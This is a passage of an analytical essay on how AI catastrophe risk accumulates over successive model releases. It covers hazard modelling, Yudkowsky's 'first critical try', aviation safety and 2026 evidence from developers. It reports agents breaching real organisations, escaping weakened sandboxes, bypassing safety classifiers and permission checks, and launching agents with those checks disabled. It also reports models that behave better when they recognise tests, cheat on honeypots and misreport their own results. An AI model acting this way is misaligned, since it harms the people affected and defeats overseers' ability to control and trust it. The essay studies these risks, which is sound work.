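The precise figures above come from rough judgments. The AI Futures Project offered its numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

| Status | Figures |
| --- | --- |
| Judgments from the AI Futures Project | 18 months at full speed, with a 75% risk; about 40% under strict safety regulation |
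| Gan's assumptions | Three quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability range; equal state and step hazard at full speed; a tenfold research speed-up; knowledge that keeps its full value |
| Fitted to the judgments | The overall scale of the hazard; the speed of capability research; 8.3% of later hazard removed per month of safety research |
| Results | A hazard that rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month; three quarters of it in the last three months |

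The 8.3 percent is the most important fitted figure, because it sets how fast knowledge accumulates. To obtain it, Gan treats the regulated case as a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share and no growth in computing power. The steps are:

1. A 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk is 0.511.
2. Waiting for a year adds 0.018, because the first model is not very dangerous.
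3. The year's research must therefore reduce the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, or to 35.6 percent of its original level.
4. Spread evenly over 12 months, this is a reduction of 8.3 percent a month.

This makes the figure very sensitive to the second judgment. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would give 3.6 percent a month, and a guess of 20 percent would give about 14.5 percent.

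The method also counts the whole improvement as the result of a year of research. Besides allowing more time for research, the regulation that the AI Futures Project had in mind would give companies reason to choose safer but more expensive designs, monitor their AI systems closely and withdraw a model caught misbehaving. If these measures account for part of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, 8.3 percent is too high an estimate of what research achieves. It could be too low if the regulation allowed less than a year of extra research.

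The total risk depends heavily on the productivity of safety research. When Gan halves that productivity and keeps the unprotected hazard fixed, the risk at full speed rises from 75 to 93.5 percent. With no safety knowledge, it would be 99.6 percent.

The 75 percent figure for full-speed risk matters less for the timing. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Lowering the full-speed risk to 25 percent would reduce the hazard at every point on the path to about a fifth of its original level, but three quarters of the danger would still come in the last three months.

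### The case for learning from weaker systems

The factor e^(−S) applies to every later model, so a method developed on the first model works just as well on the last. This makes early research very valuable. In his companion paper, Gan finds that a lab could cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent by moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, without delaying any advance in capability. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period.

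The same assumption supports *iterative deployment*, the policy of releasing a series of gradually stronger models instead of waiting to release one very strong model. Users find failures that testers missed, developers fix them while the damage is still small, and the next model benefits from the fixes. Methods that worked on an early chatbot only have to work well enough on the next model for developers to find out what needs changing, even if they would fail on a superintelligence.

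Learning from successive models works only if the problems of strong models already appear in weaker ones and developers have time to respond. On Gan's full-speed path, the lab covers the last quarter of the capability range in a single month, so developers would have little time to learn between even small steps.

### The "first critical try"

In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that weak models don't reveal enough. Developers can learn a lot from systems too weak to kill everyone, he says, but must eventually run one that could. They have to get alignment right on this "first critical try", because a sufficiently bad mistake would leave nobody to learn from it. He thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on that first try.

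He argues that developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. He also argues that a more intelligent system has options that weaker ones lacked, so some problems may first appear at a dangerous level of intelligence, and others may return after an early fix had suppressed them. For example, developers cannot observe how a system would respond to a real opportunity to overpower its operators until it has one.

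Deception makes alignment problems harder to find. Yudkowsky considers a system that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If this behavior first appears neither unusually early nor unusually late among the alignment problems of superintelligence, about half of those problems will appear only after it. Developers would then have to find them in systems that might be hiding them.

Under the break-even rule, unfamiliar failures increase the share of familiar hazard that safety methods must remove. Suppose a new generation triples the hazard, and a fifth of the tripled hazard comes from failures that no earlier model showed. If existing methods do nothing about that fifth, they must remove five sixths of the rest to break even, compared with two thirds if all the failures were familiar. If unfamiliar failures make up more than a third of the tripled hazard, even eliminating the familiar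 ones would not be enough.

In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky says that humanity could probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would accept a powerful system that could do some decisive task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he claims that developers are not on course to achieve even this in time.

### Replies to Yudkowsky

One reply is that good behaviour may carry over anyway. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that AI systems will face an extreme change of circumstances when they gain much broader powers than they had in training, but considers it at least plausible that they will still follow instructions, even with today's ordinary training methods. The essay also discusses an analogy with evolution, which shaped humans to have children, though people now use condoms, an option their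 ancestors did not have. It calls the analogy weak because humans still want to have children. However, a reader could agree that AI systems will plausibly still follow instructions and still think the risk very high.

Developers can also try to produce dangerous problems early, for instance by giving a weak model a fake opportunity to escape. Yudkowsky agrees that this could help if researchers foresee all the problems that will appear later, reproduce them in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work when the real problems appear. He doubts that they can do all three. But each problem they do foresee and solve removes some of the hazard, and someone less pessimistic about the remaining problems could think this is enough.

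It is also uncertain whether there will be one clearly critical try. If capability grows in small steps, the first system that could take control might succeed only rarely, and a failed attempt would serve as a warning. But danger can rise sharply even when capability rises smoothly. A single update may turn a model that can almost get past its monitoring into one that reliably can.

I find the objection most convincing for failures that require an opportunity weak systems never have, and less convincing for ordinary disobedience, which testers can already observe and correct. The hazard probably includes both, so safety knowledge from weaker systems will likely transfer only partially to stronger ones.

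### What happens when knowledge loses its value

Gan models partial transfer by letting knowledge fade as capability advances:

Ṡ = (new knowledge per month) − d × Ḟ × S

With d = ln 2, half of what the lab knows at the start of the takeoff period is still useful at the end. Knowledge gained halfway through decays over only half the period, so about 71 percent of it is still useful at the end.

The table gives Gan's results for a 12-month pause when the lab moves its capability research budget to safety. He rescales the hazard so that the risk without a pause is 75 percent in every row.

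| Knowledge retained | Yield of safety research by the end | Risk if the pause comes at the start | Best starting month | Risk with the best start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Unchanged | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| All | Three times as high | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| Half | Unchanged | 31% | 2.1 | 31% |
| Half | Three times as high | 30% | 9.2 | 27% |

Losing half of the knowledge roughly doubles the risk that remains after the pause. It also weakens the case for doing the research as early as possible, but waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models also make safety research more productive.

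Fading knowledge also weakens the protection from ordinary safety work done without a pause, but the table doesn't show this because of the rescaling. If the unprotected hazard instead stays at its original level, Gan's equations give a full-speed risk of about 87 percent when half of the knowledge fades, compared with 75 percent when none does.

Yudkowsky's objection involves a more severe loss of knowledge than gradual fading. To represent it, suppose that everything learned in the lower half of the capability range becomes useless at the halfway point, and that the risk without a pause is again 75 percent. Research during an early pause can then affect only the first quarter of the cumulative hazard. Even if it removed that quarter, the total risk would be about 65 percent. With full transfer, a year of early research would reduce the total risk to 15 percent.

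### Commercial aviation

In aviation, safety knowledge accumulated faster than exposure. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. With more than 14 times as many passengers, the risk to each had to fall by about 93 percent to keep total deaths from rising, and it fell by about 97 percent.

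Accidents per flight have continued to decline. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports an average of one accident per 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 and one per 810,000 in 2020–2024.

Aviation had an easier task in that the number of flights grew without each flight becoming inherently more dangerous, whereas a more capable AI model may be. Aviation also had many accidents that people could survive and study. IATA counted 46 accidents among 40.6 million flights in 2024, and only seven were fatal. Even when a crash kills everyone on board, other people can investigate it and change the next aircraft.

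AI shares part of this advantage. Bouke's review of 22 incidents, discussed earlier, shows that agents sometimes exceed their limits without causing a disaster, and developers can learn from these cases. They could not learn this way from a permanent loss of human control, so the AI Futures Project argues that AI risk assessments must look ahead.

Aviation regulators also assess risk in advance. The AI Futures Project cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a "catastrophic failure condition". Nobody can confirm such a low rate by observing a new aircraft's flights, so engineers calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts and the number of backups that would have to fail together. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, and backups that rely on similar models may fail for the same reason.

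AI incidents are not openly investigated at present, but they could be. Under international aviation rules, the country where an accident happens must investigate it, in order to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. AI developers mostly decide for themselves which incidents to publish. Governments could change this, for example by giving outside assessors the employee-level access that the AI Futures Project proposes. Investigators of AI incidents would have some advantages over crash investigators, because a developer can log everything an agent does and run the same model again in the same situation.

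Aviation's slow pace of design change is harder for AI developers to copy. The Boeing 737 entered service in 1968, and Boeing still builds its descendants, so a lesson from one crash can protect thousands of similar aircraft for decades. The most capable AI model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks. New models may inherit much from old ones, but developers have little time to discover which lessons still apply.

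Even in aviation, a design change can introduce a failure that decades of experience with earlier versions did not reveal. Boeing added flight-control software to the 737 MAX that could repeatedly push the nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the fleet only after the second crash, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing corrected the design.

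## Evidence on whether each new generation has been safer

Nobody has measured the probability that a particular AI model will cause a catastrophe. Developers and outside testers measure things that probably affect it: how much harm a model could do, how often it misbehaves, how well its safeguards hold and how widely people use it. In 2026 these measures moved in different directions. The strongest models became more capable. Anthropic's became much less likely to break out of test environments, but an OpenAI model did worse than an earlier one in a government test.

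### Developers' risk ratings

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new Claude model and a longer risk report every three to six months. Both rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Of the model classes, Mythos is usually the most capable, followed by Opus and Sonnet. Fable is Mythos with stricter safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Its misalignment ratings stayed at "very low" through July, though the qualifications grew. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 put the risk higher than for previous Sonnet models, and the rating for Opus 5, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low" in August. The company gave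 the same rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and for Mythos 5.2 in November.

Anthropic made the change because it was more uncertain after a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It had not found that Mythos 5.1 behaved worse than its predecessor. In its automated audit, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5. A worse rating can therefore mean that a developer has learned more about an existing danger. If that happened here, the earlier rating of "very low" was too optimistic.

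Labels such as "low" and "very low" are also too vague to put into a survival formula. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Mythos 5 because its summary gave the risk as "low" and the detailed assessment gave it as "very low". Few readers could have told from the rest of the summary which was right.

Anthropic bases the ratings on an argument that its risk report sets out in eight main claims. These include that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed, and that controls would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. One supporting claim relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models. This is reasonable, but it means that successive ratings aren't independent. If nobody noticed a flaw in one model, that model's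 apparently good record would count in favour of the next, which may have the same flaw. Anthropic lists several ways the assessment could be wrong, including that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

For each new model, Anthropic mostly updates its previous argument instead of making a new one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi worries that Anthropic could keep dismissing each small change until the argument no longer holds. Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5.2's stronger covert capabilities had weakened some of its claims, but thought the remaining support was more than enough for its conclusion. thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is still low. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, also agrees but questioned the risk report's method.

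### Thresholds for dangerous capability

Developers also classify models by what they could help people do if safeguards failed. A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), and Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2.

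Capability still grew without reaching the next threshold. In one exercise, participants used the models for research, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without a model would take 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still overestimated how novel its ideas were. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have met the threshold. If a developer doesn't decide this in advance, each modest improvement can seem too small to justify a change of category.

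OpenAI's cybersecurity levels have risen faster. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and first rated one Critical, GPT-6 Astra, in September. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. A higher level means that safety depends more on the safeguards, but not necessarily that the product is more dangerous, since OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards so far to these two models.

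Levels from different companies are not comparable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 does not reach the company's second cyber tier, which requires a model to run entire operations autonomously and develop new kinds of attack. This doesn't establish that Mythos 5.2 is less capable at hacking than GPT-6.2 Astra, because the two companies set different thresholds.

Another Anthropic threshold concerns whether AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. Faster progress affects cumulative risk indirectly, by leaving less time to learn from each model. Anthropic saw no sustained doubling with Opus 5.5. METR later estimated a speed-up of 1.88 times within the company (95 percent confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28), but this was for an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2. thezvi argues that, given such an estimate, Anthropic could not confidently deny a doubling. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic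 stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

### The same test on successive models

Ratings and thresholds depend on judgment, so tests that one team gives to several models are better evidence of a trend. In one such test, Anthropic weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. It tried more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping, and counted how often each model used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the results. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) covers a similar Anthropic test called Siren.

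| Model | Anthropic's misalignment rating at release | Used outside resources, first test | Misused outside resources, Siren |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Very low | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Low | 21% | 12.7% |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | Low | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Low | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The model with the best rating has the worst test results. Anthropic based its ratings on what it knew at the time, and it learned of the incidents that made it more cautious after the release of Mythos 5.

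In the first test, the rate fell by 92 percent in about five months. If this behaviour were the only source of danger, that fall would offset a twelvefold rise in the harm an escape could do. The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had placed tempting resources within reach and removed the safeguards of the released products. The task's wording also matters. In Siren, models were less likely to try to cross the environment's boundary when they were told its rules explicitly.

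In a simulation run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off the classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. Astra may have been more willing to attack, or it may have completed attacks that Sol would have tried and failed. Either would make a run without classifiers more dangerous. Better training might reduce the willingness to attack, but hacking skill will probably keep growing.

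OpenAI's alignment evaluations showed little change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but the new model and the related model Sol more often omitted known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also initially easier to *jailbreak* (prompt into bypassing their safeguards), so OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse. thezvi thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects the challenge to grow and the tests to become less trustworthy. He is probably right about the challenge, since by the break-even rule a more capable model has to misbehave less often to keep the hazard steady.

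Anthropic's safeguards against misuse also have a mixed record. Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models did. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison.

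A model can improve on average while its worst failures become more serious. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes Anthropic's card for an earlier model. Anthropic found that model more reliable and better aligned than any before it, but on the rare occasions when it failed, it sometimes took "reckless" measures to finish a difficult task. If failures become ten times rarer but the share that are severe rises twentyfold, severe failures become twice as common. Anthropic also gave the model more access and supervised it less closely because it was more reliable, so the remaining failures could do more damage.

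### The incidents of 2026 and the responses to them

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. In September it paused more training after one agent got around a network restriction and others probed US government websites. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

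Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Another case followed within days, and Anthropic later examined it in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, as was usual in AISI's cyber tests at the time, and the cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent.

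AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

What the Anthropic incidents show is disputed. thezvi recounts one criticism that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress it later walked back, attributed them to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The misconfiguration and misaligned goals could both have contributed. In Bouke's terms, configuring a test properly lowers the chance that an out-of-scope attempt succeeds, but not the chance that the model makes one.

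The sandbox results are the best evidence that Anthropic has also reduced the second probability. They cover much the same behaviour as the incidents, and the rates of that behaviour fell sharply in the models released afterwards. But Anthropic may have achieved this by training against the particular failures it had just seen, in which case the improvement may not extend to new kinds of failure.

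Anthropic also reported in August that automated researchers had mitigated ten target failures. If the method works more generally, stronger models could speed up safety research as well as capability research, contrary to the baseline in Gan's model of capability and knowledge. But ten failures are a small sample, and they were already known when they were chosen as targets.

In late November Anthropic went further and postponed the initial training of its next generation from November to January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it. The company is using the time to improve its alignment standards and protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It is moving dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, and may extend the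 delay if progress is too slow. Like OpenAI's pauses, this shows that a developer will accept some delay for the sake of safety, but nobody has measured how much any of these pauses reduced the hazard.

### Why incident counts are a poor measure of hazard

The number of published incidents rose during 2026, but this alone does not mean that models became more dangerous. The number depends on how much people use AI, how often it misbehaves, how many cases developers notice and how many they disclose.

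| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks given to agents | 1 million | 10 million |
| Chance of an incident per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 500 |
| Share that developers notice | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that they publish | 50% | 80% |
| Published incidents | 10 | 240 |

Here, published incidents rise 24-fold even though the chance of an incident per task halves. Actual incidents rise fivefold, so the yearly danger may well have grown. Better reporting explains only part of the increase in published incidents. The rest comes from a larger number of tasks rather than greater danger per task.

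Several of these factors changed in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to publish incident reports more often. It covers cases such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website and a model getting around a restriction on paid data. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July and September, and a year earlier outsiders might never have heard of such cases.

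Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that both models cost less than their predecessors and produce text up to 30 percent faster. In early testing, Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, and many of the earlier blocks may have been false alarms. Lower prices and fewer interruptions are still likely to lead people to give the models more work.

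Incident rates are more useful than counts. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched other agents with those checks disabled. Such cases occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions (model outputs) that Anthropic monitored, which could still mean almost 100 per million. The rate also includes only the cases that the monitors caught, and Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing a secondary task covertly. If models get better at hiding what they do, incident reports could become less frequent while the danger grows.

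### Models that recognise tests

Test scores become less reliable if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20 percent of the situations it takes to be real and in 2 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises one test in ten, its measured rate is 18.2 percent. If its successor recognises nine in ten and is otherwise identical, the measured rate drops nearly fivefold, to 3.8 percent, even though the successor behaves no better in real use.

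Recent models seem to recognise tests more often. Both versions of Claude 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested, so Anthropic also looks for these suspicions with tools that examine a model's internal workings. A separate judge model then scores whether awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this influence in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, test awareness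 changes behaviour.

Awareness at that level could explain only a small part of the improvement on the first sandbox test. If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43 percent of the scenarios and never misbehaved in those, its overall rate of 3.1 percent would mean a rate of about 5.4 percent in the rest, far below the 39 percent for Mythos 5. For the rate in unrecognised scenarios to have stayed at 39 percent, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise at least 92 percent of the scenarios and never misbehave in those. That is possible, since a weakened sandbox with tasks that require an escape may look more like a test than an ordinary audit does. The judge may also have missed some cases.

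*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. The models were given a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the line. This could be a real improvement, or Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test.

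peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days. Across the whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought that even some of these cases were grading errors, because the model's account of its solutions looked honest. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its own code. On an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, it also cheated, and peralice's impression is that outside the recognisable traps it lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5.

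## Uncertainty about how hard alignment is

Someone unsure how hard alignment is may hold several hypotheses about the hazard. Averaging the hazards into one figure and compounding it gives the right answer for a single release but can greatly overstate the risk for a long series, as in the earlier case of even odds. Because all the releases share the same alignment difficulty, the correct method is to compound the risk within each hypothesis and then average the results.

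### Two possible worlds

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that alignment is hard, in which case each release carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Otherwise alignment is easy, and each release carries a risk of 0.01 percent. The total risk after 100 releases follows in three steps:

1. The chance of survival in the hard world is 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent.
2. In the easy world it is 0.9999^100, or 99 percent.
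3. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.006 + 0.8 × 0.990 = 0.793, so the total risk is about 21 percent.

The average hazard is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.01%, or about 1% per release. Compounding that over 100 releases gives a total risk of 64%, three times the correct figure.

| Releases | Total risk, compounding within each world first | Total risk, compounding the average hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
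| 10 | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 21% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 99.996% |
| 10,000 | 71% | Almost 100% |

Alignment is either hard for all 100 releases or for none of them, so there is an 80 percent chance that no release carries the 5 percent risk. Compounding the average risk would be correct if the difficulty of alignment were determined independently for each release. About 20 of the 100 releases would then carry the 5 percent risk, and the chance that none did would be close to zero.

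The correct total stays between 20 and 30 percent for a long time but eventually rises above 30 percent, because even a risk of 0.01 percent per release adds up. After 10,000 releases, a catastrophe has probably happened in the easy world too.

### Jensen's inequality and the long run

The general result is that uncertainty about a fixed hazard makes survival at least as likely as the average hazard implies. In terms of cumulative hazard,

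average of e^(−H) ≥ e^(−average H)

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies because the survival curve flattens as H grows. Raising H from 0 to 1 lowers survival by 63 percentage points, but raising it from 1 to 2 lowers it by only 23. Averaging the hazards therefore underestimates survival. It lowers the hazard in the hard world, where catastrophe is almost certain and survival changes little, and raises it in the easy world, where survival falls much more. Shulman's objection to averaging the later risks in Thorstad's model rests on the same inequality, and it applies equally to uncertainty about how productive safety research is.

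The result depends on the unknown fact affecting every release in the same direction. It fails in the earlier case where exactly one of 100 releases is fatal, because if one release is fatal, the others are not.

Surviving an infinite series of releases is possible only in worlds where the cumulative hazard is finite, so the chance of surviving forever cannot exceed the probability of those worlds. A constant hazard has a finite sum only if it is zero. If the hazard is constant within each world, the chance of surviving forever therefore equals the probability that the hazard is zero. In the example, the hazard is above zero in both worlds, so that chance is zero. If the easy world's risk instead started at 0.01 percent and halved with each release, its cumulative hazard would be about 0.0002, and the chance of surviving forever would be just under 80 percent.

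Two worlds are a crude way to describe uncertainty, and many statisticians would use a continuous range of hazards instead. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give the formulas for a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. Let H be the cumulative hazard at the mean rate, and let c be the variance of the hazard divided by the square of its mean. Averaging the survival curves over the distribution gives

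S = (1 + cH)^(−1/c)

A gamma distribution gives no probability to a hazard of exactly zero, so the probability of survival still tends to zero, but much more slowly than under a known hazard. The table uses a mean hazard of 1 percent per release.

| Releases | Survival if the hazard is known | Survival if c = 1 | Survival if c = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 9% | 40% |
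| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 1% | 22% |

The two-world example, with a c of 3.9, has almost the same mean and spread as the gamma distribution in the last column. But its total risk after 1,000 releases is 28 percent, compared with 60 percent for the gamma distribution. The difference comes from the very low hazards. The two-world example puts 80 percent of its probability on a risk of 0.01 percent, while the gamma distribution puts only about a quarter at or below that level. Nobody has data on this part of the distribution. Sepulveda-Jimenez argues that a single figure for risk over such long periods is best read as a statement of the modeller's assumptions, and this example supports his argument.

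### An average hazard that falls while no world becomes safer

Imagine 10,000 copies of the world, 2,000 of them hard and 8,000 easy, with the same risks as before.

| Releases so far | Hard worlds left | Easy worlds left | Average risk at the next release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1,197 | 7,992 | 0.66% |
| 50 | 154 | 7,960 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 12 | 7,920 | 0.017% |

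The risk in each surviving world stays the same, but the average across them falls nearly sixtyfold because most of the worlds where alignment is hard have ended in catastrophe.

Demographers have the same problem with human death rates. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) develops life tables for people who differ in *frailty*, their underlying susceptibility to death. Frail people tend to die first, which leaves a more robust group at higher ages. Standard life tables don't account for this, so they underestimate how fast individuals age.

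Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, apply the idea to released convicts, who become less likely to reoffend as time passes. This could happen even if no individual changes, as long as some are reformed from the start and others are incorrigible. In their numerical example, 80 percent of the group has a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest have a constant hazard of 0.01. The group's observed hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units of time.

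Vaupel and Missov give an exact rule for the effect. The change in the average hazard equals the average change in individuals' hazards minus the variance of the hazard among survivors. In the two-world example, the variance is about 0.0004, so the average risk drops by 0.04 percentage points after the first release, from 1.01 to 0.97 percent. If the risk in each world grows by 1 percent of its current value with each release, that adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average at first, so the average still falls while both worlds become more dangerous.

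Selection can even make the observed hazard rise and then fall. Vaupel and Yashin describe a population in which 5 percent are immune and everyone else faces a steadily rising hazard. The observed hazard climbs to about 0.065 and then drops below 0.01, although by then the susceptible members face a hazard of 0.15. They suggest this might explain why divorce rates rise and then fall with the length of a marriage. A forecaster who averages over hypotheses about AI could similarly get a risk curve that looks like a time of perils, even if none of the hypotheses includes one.

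The population here consists of hypotheses, since there is only one real world. The falling average describes what a forecaster should expect after a run of safe releases, but it is not evidence that developers have made anything safer.

### The same problem with AI agents' failures

A recent dispute about AI agents concerns this distinction. METR measures an agent by its *time horizon*, the time a human would need for a task that the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing per minute of human time, is constant. The time horizon is then the agent's half-life, and tasks it completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long. In February 2026, after other analysts had fitted curves with a falling hazard, Ord concluded that the hazard declines as a task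 goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these curves cannot support that conclusion. METR fits a standard curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. If the 80 percent horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, the same curve could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazard rises. Ord had noted in a footnote to the first paper that averaging over different rates could create an apparent decline.

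Running the agent several times on the same task can help separate the explanations. Suppose an agent completes half of all tasks of a certain length. If it has a 50 percent chance of completing each task, two runs will both succeed on about a quarter of the tasks. If it always completes the same half and always fails the rest, two runs will both succeed on half of them. Agreement between runs therefore indicates how much the agent's chance of success varies from task to task. In METR's data, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs had been independent.

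Zhao applied a formal version of this test to METR's public data and found no clear evidence that the hazard declines within a task. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, the results suggested that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. In the newer dataset, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise in hazard. The method also relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify, such as that repeated runs of the same task are independent.

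Researchers can run an agent on the same task repeatedly, but they can't rerun history with the same alignment difficulty and count how often it ends in catastrophe. They need other evidence that the hazard has really fallen, such as tests of what models do and why.

### How hard researchers think alignment is

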